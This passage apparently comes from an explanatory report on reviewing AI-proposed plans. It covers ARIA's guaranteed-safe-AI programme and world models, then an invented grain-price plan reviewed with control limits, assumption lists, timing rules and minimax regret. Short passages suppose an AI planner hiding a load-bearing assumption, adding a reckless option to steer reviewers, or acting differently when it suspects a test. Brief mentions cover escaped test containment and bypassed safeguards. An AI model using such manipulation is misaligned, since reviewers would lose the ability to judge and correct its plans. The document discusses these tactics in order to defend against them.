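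The only good way to tell which row applies is to try the simulation on comparable interventions whose results are known. For the grain plan, that means earlier government purchases and export bans. Given only what people knew beforehand, the simulation should reproduce how traders and foreign governments reacted. If it uses a language model, the events should be more recent than the model's training data, which may otherwise include the results. The purchases should also be about as large as the planned one, and as public, since traders who hear a forecast may act on it. A simulator learned from data, which is one kind of world model, needs the same test.

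The reviewer may find very few comparable cases, and should then give little weight to a simulation run that shows no problems. A run that does show a problem is useful even if the simulation is untested. If simulated sellers agree on a minimum price and then cheat one another, the reviewer doesn't need to know how likely that is before asking what would stop real sellers from doing the same.

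## Britain's programme to check AI against mathematical world models

A mathematical proof can cover everything that could happen in a model, including combinations of events nobody would think to test, while a clean run of a simulation is evidence only about that run. In 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed that developers of powerful AI should have to supply such proofs, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, based a programme on the idea. If the approach worked for markets and ecosystems, a reviewer could check a plan against a model of all its relevant effects and would hardly need to draw a control structure.

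### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that uses the world model to check whether the AI, or one of its plans, meets the specification. It produces a proof that the specification is met, or at least an upper limit on the probability that the AI will break it.

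For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other road users. As the car drove, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still held, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not.

The case for proofs is that testing can miss serious faults. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely may become less safe once human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. A world model that left out this change would also be wrong.

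The definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects" relevant to the specification. The model doesn't have to be complete, though, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. For the grain plan, a reviewer can check "never buy more than 50,000 tonnes a month" against the AI's orders, with almost no model of the market. Checking "never cause a food shortage abroad" requires a model of harvests, shipping and every government that might restrict its exports.

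Writing the specification is also hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) suggests limiting the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The grain plan is meant to make grain cheaper, which reduces farmers' income, so a strict version of this rule would forbid it. Under a looser version, somebody would have to decide how much farmers may lose.

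### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that scientists have made |
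| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, perhaps written by a machine, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. But the paper says this may not be possible for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. A machine would then have to learn or write the model. One suggestion is that language models could write it as a program that experts can read, though the paper says predictive accuracy is likely to be a main challenge. That challenge is serious for ecosystems, where conflicting models have fitted the same microcosm records.

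An audit at level 3 works only if the experts know enough to spot a mistake. A model of Macquarie Island's rabbits might have passed or failed depending on which ecologists audited it. Level 4 is little help with people, because the laws of physics are not enough to predict what a grain trader will do. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore mix levels, for example by using a strong model of the AI's sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. But wherever those people affect safety, the guarantee is only as reliable as the weaker model.

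Their list of possible applications nevertheless includes a "climate agent" that would design ways to stabilise the climate and verify that ecosystems stayed healthy. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that verifiable models of how AI affects its environment "remain challenging to construct".

### A range of behaviours for each person

The paper expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. To avoid predicting people, it suggests a world model that gives each person a set of possible behaviours without estimating how likely each one is. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every combination of behaviours. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply by a co-author of the paper, compares this to claiming only that a temperature will stay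 below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact.

This would avoid the mistake in the earlier example of five grain traders, where a simulation with the right average behaviour missed the hoarding. If each trader's set includes hoarding, the verifier has to check what happens when they all hoard at once.

However, a set wide enough to include what actually happens may be too wide to support any useful proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government will sell 100,000 tonnes of imported grain, and the specification requires the total supply on the market to rise. Each of 50 traders may respond by holding back some grain.

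| Most that each trader may hold back | Most that all 50 may hold back | Worst-case change in supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | +50,000 tonnes |
| 2,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 0 |
| 3,000 tonnes | 150,000 tonnes | −50,000 tonnes |

If the model limits each of the 50 traders to holding back 1,000 tonnes, the verifier can prove that the plan meets the specification. If the limit is 3,000 tonnes, it can't, even if nobody expects all the traders to hold back that much. A modeller who needs a proof will be tempted to choose the smaller figure. That choice is defensible if it's based on a physical limit, such as the size of the traders' warehouses, but there is no such limit on a foreign government's decision to ban exports. The modeller must also remember to include that government, because the proof covers only the people and organisations in the model.

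Sometimes a verifier should fail to find a proof. If a model of Bear Stearns had allowed every lender to refuse an overnight loan, no verifier could have proved that the bank would survive. But the same is true of any bank that can't manage without overnight loans, including those that never fail, so a reviewer who insisted on a proof would reject many harmless plans. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about a similar problem in gatekeeping AI agents. A gatekeeper with a fixed set of rules will reject some safe programs, though it need not let dangerous ones through.

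### How small errors add up

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model is right. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
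| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the model has a 0.001 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only about 37% assurance. Cutting that chance to 0.0001 raises the assurance to about 90%. These figures are minimums, because a plan may be safe even when the model is wrong, but a reviewer who has only the proof can't count on more.

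The difficulty is finding ε. On a production line, engineers could compare the model's predictions with many thousands of repetitions. By the rule applied to the mosquito trials, they would need about 30,000 steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε was below 0.0001. In a grain market with one step per day, that would take 82 years. Most of those days would also have come before the plan, and the plan may change how the market works. The paper itself advises assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

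The formula suits a model that occasionally gets a step wrong, but not one with an assumption that is wrong throughout, such as the tuna scientists' reliance on declared catches. If there is a 10% chance that such an assumption is false, a proof that depends on it can't give more than 90% assurance, however many steps the plan takes.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, removed one source of error by having language models write the rules of small artificial worlds as programs and accepting only programs that passed automatic checks. In all 24 test runs, the accepted programs predicted all 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted one step at a time made at least one mistake in every run.

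But people already knew the rules of these worlds. Schwoebel and colleagues stress that "verified" means only that a program respects the declared rules and passes the tests, not that it matches the real system. When they used a weaker language model to write the programs, the checks accepted every program, although none was fully correct.

Another way to limit errors is to approve the AI for a short period and verify it again before it continues. If each step has a 0.001 chance of error, a ten-step period has an assurance of 99%. Over a hundred such periods, or 1,000 steps, the assurance falls back to 37% unless people use the pauses to correct the model or stop the plan.

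*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a better arrangement, in which the main controller may take only actions that a simpler backup controller can recover from. The verifier then needs to look only a few steps ahead. This works where there is a safe state to return to and somebody knows how to reach it. A self-driving car, for example, can pull over. A government can stop buying grain, but it can't make another country lift an export ban that the purchases provoked, and a gene drive may be impossible to reverse once released.

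### Does a dangerous AI show that good models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can, but as the grain trader case shows, including enough uncertainty may leave nothing to prove. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over intuition, but a control structure also makes assumptions explicit, without adding a percentage that may look more reliable than it is.

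In their most interesting reply, they point out that many accounts of how people could lose control of AI involve it carrying out complicated plans with high reliability. If AI can do that, they argue, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

This doesn't follow for the kind of model a reviewer needs, because causing harm takes less knowledge than ruling it out. An arsonist needs to find only one place where a forest will burn, not all of them as a fire service does. An AI can also correct its course as it goes, without having predicted what would happen. It can be good at reaching a goal while knowing little about the side effects, as the managers on Macquarie Island were when they removed every cat without being able to say how many more rabbits there would be. An open-ended plan may be dangerous because the AI behind it doesn't understand the plan's other effects.

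### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues give the argument some support in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and they show how to recover that model from the agent's choices.

For example, suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and a researcher wants to know what probability the agent assigns to this. The researcher sets a task of 100 pulls in which the agent's first move commits it to one of two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches 30, it is acting as if the probability is about 30%. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the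 whole model.

The theorem also limits the error. Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The recovered value of a probability *P* is then wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the recovered model's estimate of a 30% probability will be off by at most 7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the maximum error is about 0.5 points, so the model could put the probability at zero or at more than five times its true value. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events at all. This is a serious gap for a safety review, because a rare event can destroy an institution, as the loss of secured lending destroyed Bear Stearns.

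The theorem depends on four conditions about the environment that an open system is likely to break.

| Condition | What an open system may contain instead |
|---|---|
| The environment has a finite set of possible states | Developments that nobody has listed |
| Each action always has the same probabilities | Traders who learn about the plan and change their behaviour |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Extinctions and other permanent changes |
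| The agent can see the full state | Undeclared catches and private beliefs |

The third condition matters most to a reviewer, because it excludes irreversible harm.

In practice, the agent may not need to be as capable as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

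*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which ARIA helped fund, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the full state. The goals must still refer to the real state of the world, because an agent can meet goals that refer only to its observations without knowing the underlying world. In the tuna fishery, an AI that had to keep declared catches below the limit could have succeeded perfectly without learning anything about the undeclared fish.

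Whether a recovered model covers side effects therefore depends on which goals the agent is good at. An AI that can only lower the price of grain may not have learned how this affects farmers. To rely on its model of farming, a reviewer would need evidence that the AI could also protect or ruin small farms if asked.

The model would also be hard to read. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is a table of up to 2,000 probabilities. A system described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, and nobody could audit a table that large. The method relies on what the agent chooses rather than what it says it believes, but an AI that chose differently when it suspected a test would still give the researchers a false model.

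The theorem still supports part of the original argument. If its conditions held and an AI could reliably achieve many different long-term goals in a grain market, the AI would contain a good model of that market. Richens and colleagues hope that people could use such models to make AI safer. They also conclude that no agent can be sure of succeeding at long tasks in a system if nobody can feasibly learn how it works. An AI might still attempt such tasks, and a reviewer would need to judge its plan.

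### Moving the problem

The simplest criticism of guaranteed safe AI comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. It argues that the approach hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to work on threat modelling, which starts by asking what they are worried about and is close to hazard analysis. Like guaranteed safe AI, threat modelling can't deal with a danger that nobody lists, but it takes less work and doesn't produce a figure that people might mistake for a guarantee.

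In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near future. One example is the Perseverance Mars mission, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing. That gap matters because landings can fail, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a rough model can be good enough. Its example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat, but treating it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The paper concedes that this approximation has no certified error limit. The robot's makers could also measure real bounces, and rubber doesn't change its behaviour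 in response to a plan, whereas people in markets and institutions can.

The reply also predicts that AI will help people build better models faster. That is reasonable, but AI can't supply observations that nobody made, such as rabbit counts from a period when Macquarie Island had neither cats nor the virus.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, supports verification but agrees that current methods rest on assumptions that "collapse" in open-ended settings. Delgrange proposes that an agent should keep measuring how well its model matches the world and limit its guarantees accordingly. For example, a warehouse delivery robot might find a promising shortcut that it has rarely used, where forklifts could be moving. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified. A reviewer could use a model that showed where its guarantees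 stopped, but for a large intervention in a market, much of what mattered might lie in the uncertified part.

### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

The first version of ARIA's programme, in February 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper", which Dalrymple described as an AI that would fully understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models the gatekeeper relied on. The programme would demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. If that succeeded, Dalrymple hoped countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only with such safeguards.

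Even then, the programme avoided the hardest systems in its early demonstrations. A suitable application had to be "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and good measurements. The rabbits on Macquarie Island would not have qualified, for lack of consensus. An application also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small differences at the start would not lead to very different results.

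*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British teams would work on applications as part of a £59 million programme. One team studied pharmaceutical supply chains, which are closer to a market than most of the suggested applications. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

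ARIA changed its plans for the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. The programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for modelling and proof, but general-purpose models now seemed likely to gain many of those abilities soon. ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed and put more effort into tools that would let any AI write proofs and people check them.

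ARIA later also dropped the next round of applications that combined software with physical systems. It had wanted these to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than general-purpose chat access. It had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but says rapid progress proved this wrong.

Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple as director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Neither reason was that world models had failed, and Ammann still hopes to extend mathematical guarantees to systems such as energy networks and medical devices as the tools improve.

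The programme now starts with cybersecurity. In an earlier American project, software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Software is a good subject for proof because its rules are already written down and change only when somebody changes them. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification".

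In ecological and macroeconomic modelling, the programme aims to make models easier to audit and more useful to decision-makers. Ammann writes that the goal is "not certified autonomy". The programme may also have to check these models for consistency instead of correctness. A model can be consistent with itself and with the evidence but still be wrong, as many of the models of the microcosms must have been. The change from 2024 is smaller than it may seem, because Dalrymple had already proposed using epidemic models mainly to support human decisions. But it does mean that reviewers should not expect this programme to certify an AI that acts on an economy or an ecosystem by itself.

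Ammann also observes that as proof search improves, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds had earlier made much the same point, as a criticism.

The cybersecurity work has just begun. In June 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for teams working in eight-week sprints. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed a further deadline of 31 October, with £2.5–3.5 million for each team. By late November, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has not yet reported results from these projects.

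Better containment could prevent incidents like those in which Claude reached the real internet, if whoever sets up the test installs it correctly. Similar tools could probably prove that the grain plan's purchasing software will never order more than its monthly limit, but not how those orders would affect the price of grain.

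## Reviewing an AI plan without a complete model

None of the eight cases provides a model that could predict everything an open-ended plan would do. But a reviewer can try examining the grain plan with smaller tools from those cases, such as the partial diagram and the rule agreed in advance.

This fuller version is invented, including all the plan's figures. An AI system advises the government of a country where grain costs $300 a tonne. It proposes to cut the price by a tenth, to $270, within two years. The government would sell grain from its emergency reserve, lend farmers money to grow more, let traders import grain without a licence, and release a beetle that eats a crop-destroying moth.

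### What the reviewer can draw

As in STPA, the reviewer begins by listing the possible losses. People could go hungry, farmers could go bankrupt, the country could face a failed harvest with an empty reserve, and the beetle could wipe out a native insect or damage another crop. The reviewer should write this list rather than the AI, because an AI whose task is to lower the price might count only a high price as a loss.

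Four government bodies would carry out the plan. The cabinet gives them orders on the AI's advice, and the reviewer can withhold permission.

| Who acts | What they can do | What they learn, and when | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve agency | Sell grain or stop selling | Market prices, weekly | How much grain traders hold, and what price they are waiting for |
| State farm bank | Lend money or postpone repayments | Missed payments, every three months | What farmers will plant once grain is cheaper |
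| Customs service | Admit or block cargoes | Each cargo, on arrival | Which foreign governments would restrict exports |
| Environment agency | Permit or refuse the release | Field surveys, once a year | What else the beetle eats |

Some gaps in the last column are easier to fill than others. The reserve agency could ask the largest traders about their stocks, as the Bank of England asked financial firms, though its questions might warn them of the sales. Biologists could test the beetle's diet. But no research can reveal what a foreign government will do if it hasn't decided. The reviewer should still draw a box for each party whose behavior is unknown, so that somebody has to ask what would happen if that party acted in the most damaging way.

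A reviewer can use even this partial diagram to check "sell reserve grain" against the four categories of unsafe control action. The least obvious danger is that the agency stops selling too soon. Mills that had come to rely on the sales would suddenly have to buy elsewhere, and the price could jump above $300, so stopping the plan can also do harm.

### Limits that need no forecast

The reviewer can't predict how traders will react but can limit what the government does.

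| Step | The AI's proposal | Limit on size and place | Duration | Who must permit more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve sales | 40,000 tonnes a month, nationwide, for two years | 20,000 tonnes a month, in two provinces | Six months | The cabinet and the reviewer |
| Farm loans | 50,000 farms | 2,000 farms in two districts | One harvest | The farm bank and the reviewer |
| Import rule | Every port, permanently | One port, 50,000 tonnes a month | Six months | Parliament |
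| Beetle | Release in every province | Sealed greenhouses only | Until the diet tests end | The environment agency and neighbouring countries |

The reserve holds a million tonnes. The agency would sell 960,000 tonnes and keep 40,000 under the AI's proposal, but with the limit it would sell at most 120,000 and keep at least 880,000, however traders behaved. The geographic limit is less reliable for grain, because traders can carry it between provinces. It works better for loans, because farms don't move.

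Each permission expires unless somebody renews it, so the plan stops if officials forget about it. As with the mosquito trials, officials can't learn from a small step what a large one would provoke. If the first six months go well, they have a reason to try selling somewhat more, but not eight times as much.

### What has to be true for the plan to work

The reviewer next lists the plan's assumptions. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a method for this that the research organisation RAND developed, mainly for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends on them, and vulnerable, meaning that future events could overturn them. For each one, they choose signposts, which are warning signs that the assumption is failing, shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare for it. For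 example, someone who has to drive an unreliable car to an important dinner can have it repaired (shaping) or join a breakdown service (hedging).

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, adapts this method to safety. Every warning sign must come with the assumption behind it, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Leveson later suggested that a check for changes in the catalyst could have served as such a sign at Moerdijk.

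For the grain plan, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | How often to check | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders resell the reserve grain they buy | Prices rise, or mills run short, while the agency is selling | Daily | Stop selling to traders and send grain straight to the mills |
| Borrowers can repay when grain is cheaper | More than 5% of them miss a payment | Every three months | Postpone repayments and make no new loans |
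| Foreign suppliers keep exporting | A supplier announces restrictions or a poor harvest | Weekly | Stop reserve sales and order from other countries |
| The beetle eats only the moth | It eats anything else in the greenhouse | Daily during tests | Destroy the colony |
| Officials wait for permission | Approvals take longer than they used to | Monthly | Add reviewers, or let small steps proceed without approval |

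The last row comes from Leveson's study of the American space shuttle programme, where engineers could start to work around a safety review if approvals took too long. The diagram should therefore include the reviewer too.

Leveson recommends asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail, because estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. The batteries on Boeing's 787 airliner were assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in the first 52,000. This advice suits the grain plan, because an export ban is clearly possible even though nobody can calculate its probability.

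The drawback is that the list of possible failures can become very long. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but none helped predict the loss. Leveson proposes dropping any check that isn't tied to an assumption. In a trial at a drinking-water plant, a related method produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new, and the plant adopted 14. This suggests that the work is manageable and staff find it useful, but not that it has prevented an accident.

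The people running a plan must also be unable to ignore the warning signs or change them. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the chemical plant's staff turned off the refrigeration that kept a dangerous liquid cool and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it could no longer give an early warning. The reserve agency will want its sales to look successful, so a different body should set the price that counts as a warning. Leveson similarly suggests giving such monitoring to an independent organisation.

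A planner much cleverer than its reviewers might defeat this kind of review by supplying the list of assumptions itself. It could omit the assumption most likely to fail, by mistake or on purpose, and list fifty harmless ones. Dewar found that outsiders often notice what planners have missed, especially if the planners present the list as all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The head of planning was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered this.

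The grain reviewer should therefore write a separate list before reading the AI's. An early exercise for the US Army suggests how to start. Experts imagined waking after 30 years asleep and asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the army now did. The grain reviewer could imagine waking in two years and might ask whether a neighbouring country had closed its border, then check whether the AI had mentioned that possibility.

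But Dewar's planners were people with no obvious reason to mislead anyone. If an AI can predict which assumptions its reviewers will think of, a second list gives little protection, and the reviewer should rely more on the limits. A limit of 20,000 tonnes a month works even if everyone has overlooked the assumption that fails, as long as people at the reserve agency control the warehouses and the AI can't issue the orders.

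### Is there time to stop?

A warning helps only if it comes early enough, so the reviewer applies a timing rule to each danger:

time to detect + time to decide + time to reverse < time to serious harm

The relief devices at Moerdijk were too slow in this sense. In the grain plan, the fastest danger is hoarding. Traders might buy the reserve grain and store it, expecting the price to rise once the agency has less left to sell. Suppose shops in poor districts would run out of flour 15 days after the hoarding began. The agency surveys prices weekly, the cabinet needs 5 days to agree on a response, and trucks need 10 days to bring emergency grain to the mills. The response could therefore take 22 days, a week too long.

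The reviewer can ask for daily price checks, a stop that the cabinet has authorised in advance, and trucks already under contract. Detection then takes 1 day, the decision 2 and the reversal 7, for a total of 10 days.

| Danger | Detect (days) | Decide (days) | Reverse (days) | Total (days) | Serious harm after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding, original plan | 7 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 15 days | Fails |
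| Hoarding, with daily checks and a pre-authorised stop | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 15 days | Passes |
| Farmers unable to repay | 90 | 30 | 30 | 150 | 365 days | Passes |
| Beetle eating other species | 365 | 30 | Impossible | No limit | Unknown | Fails |

The beetle fails however slowly it does harm, because nobody can collect the beetles again. More frequent surveys wouldn't help.

If a foreign government banned exports, the country could use its reserve to replace the lost imports while it found new suppliers, which might take 120 days. The new rule limits imports to 50,000 tonnes a month. At that rate, the 880,000 tonnes left under the reviewer's limits could last more than 17 months, while the 40,000 tonnes left under the AI's proposal would last 24 days. The import rule could therefore pass the timing test when reviewed on its own but fail it when reviewed together with the AI's reserve sales.

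The time to serious harm is usually the least certain number, so the reviewer should use the shortest plausible estimate. If shops could run out in 9 days, even the improved plan would fail. The agency should also rehearse the stop before it sells any grain. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September 2026, but it didn't work when needed.

The rule also works only if there is a warning. Some systems change abruptly with nothing unusual beforehand, and a lender who plans to stop funding a bank has good reason not to announce it. For each danger, the reviewer should therefore ask whether the harm could arrive before the warning sign. If it could, only measures already in place can help, such as storing some grain in the poor districts before the first sale to protect against hoarding, or keeping a large reserve in case of an export ban.

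### Choosing a plan when the models disagree

The reviewer still has to decide whether a limited plan is better than the full plan or no plan. Researchers call a decision "deeply uncertain" when people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities. In such cases, the reviewer can test each option in several rival models, as the tuna scientists did, and compare how much they would regret choosing it under each model.

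*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as how far an option falls short of the best one available if a particular model is true:

regret = best score in that model − this option's score

Under the minimax regret rule, the reviewer finds each option's worst regret across the models and picks the option whose worst regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote the original paper on this rule in 1951.

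Suppose the reviewer has three models. In the first, traders quickly resell the reserve grain. In the second, they hold some back. In the third, they hoard it, a neighbour bans exports, and any beetles released in the open attack other species. The staged plan keeps to the reviewer's limits, so its beetles stay in the greenhouse. The scores combine all gains and losses relative to doing nothing.

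| Option | Traders resell | Traders hold some back | Hoarding, export ban and harmful beetles | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 10 | 6 | −40 | 40 |
| Staged plan | 7 | 5 | −8 | 8 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The full plan's worst regret is 40, because in the third model the country would have been 40 points better off doing nothing. Doing nothing has a worst regret of 10, because it misses the full plan's gain in the first model. The staged plan has the smallest worst regret, at 8.

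This comparison partly answers the complaint that caution has victims too. A reviewer who looked only at the worst outcome would choose to do nothing, since its worst score is 0. But that choice would harm families who can't afford bread, just as leaving the cats on Macquarie Island would have harmed seabirds. Regret includes the benefits those families would lose. The reviewer should also check whether doing nothing scores 0. If a drought was likely to push the price up anyway, the table would leave out some of the harm from inaction.

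The result is sensitive to the scores. If the staged plan scored −12 in the third model instead of −8, its worst regret would be 12 and doing nothing would rank first. The reviewer needs only enough evidence to say whether the loss would be greater or less than 10 points, not an exact figure. Without that evidence, the comparison can't show whether the staged plan is better than doing nothing.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each model is, so one far-fetched disaster could lead a reviewer to reject a good plan. Comparing average scores under rough probabilities can help. If the first two models are equally likely, the staged plan has the highest average score when the third model's probability is between about 6% and 43%. Below that range the full plan does better, and above it doing nothing does. A reviewer may be able to justify placing the probability somewhere in that range even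 if they can't justify an exact figure.

More awkwardly, the answer can depend on an option nobody would choose. If the reviewer crosses out the full plan, the best scores become 7, 5 and 0. The staged plan's worst regret is still 8, but the worst regret from doing nothing falls from 10 to 7, so the rule now selects doing nothing. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) calls this dependence a recognised weakness of the rule. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski (2019) replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that ignoring such options isn't a virtue in itself.

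Manski's reply is reasonable when a neutral party proposes the options, but here the AI proposes them. An AI that wanted approval for the staged plan could propose a reckless one alongside it to make doing nothing look worse. Reviewers should repeat the comparison without any option they would certainly refuse, and look for a plan that ranks first both times.

Dropping the import rule might produce one. Suppose a narrower plan, with only the reserve sales and the loans, scores 6, 4 and −5. Its worst regret is 5 whether or not the full plan is on the list, and in both cases that is lower than the worst regret of doing nothing.

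### When a stop rule makes people rush

The −5 depends on the stop working, but people who know about a stop rule may act differently. This happened in China in January 2016, when the country introduced a "circuit breaker" to calm its stock markets. Trading would halt for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by more than 5% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7%.

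*Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that prices fell 7% on Monday 4 January, the circuit breaker's first day in use, and trading stopped that afternoon. On Thursday the breaker closed the markets half an hour after they opened, and late that evening the regulator suspended its use. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December.

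A trading halt leaves investors unable to sell their shares, whatever news arrives. Some therefore sell early as the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, and their sales push it closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically and compares the model with American trading data from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile as the market approached a halt, and the increase was steepest near the threshold, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This is evidence for the magnet effect but not proof, because falling markets tend to be volatile anyway.

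The breaker wasn't the only cause of the fall in China. BOFIT points out that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility.

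The grain plan could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agency announced that it would stop all sales if the price reached $320. At $315, traders would expect the sales to end soon and the price to jump, so they would hold grain back. If enough traders did so, the price would reach $320 because of the rule.

The reviewer can make the stop less attractive to hoarders by agreeing that the agency will stop selling to traders but send grain straight to the mills. This should lower the price and leave anyone who has hoarded grain with a loss. The threshold should also be well outside the normal range. BOFIT notes that China's breaker would have halted trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone, and the grain agency could do the same calculation with past prices before choosing a threshold.

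Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, also advises regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working rather than rely on price alone. For the grain plan, a price rise could trigger an inspection of the mills instead of an immediate stop. If the mills were short of grain even though the agency had been selling plenty, hoarding would be a likely explanation. The inspectors would have to finish within the two days allowed for the decision.

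### Plans that are safe only separately

A plan can pass every test and still do harm when combined with another. Suppose the government wants to keep at least 700,000 tonnes in reserve. The staged sales would leave 880,000. A second AI, working for the foreign ministry, proposes to send 250,000 tonnes abroad as food aid, which by itself would leave 750,000. If different reviewers approve both plans, the reserve falls to 630,000.

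The same thing can happen within a single plan. For example, a farmer might grow 100 tonnes of grain at a cost of $24,000. At $300 a tonne, the farmer has $6,000 left and can afford loan repayments of $4,000 a year. If the plan succeeds and the price falls to $270, only $3,000 is left, $1,000 less than the repayments. At that price, the loan would pay for itself only if it raised the harvest by nearly 15% at no extra cost. A reviewer who looked at the loans separately might have approved them based on today's price.

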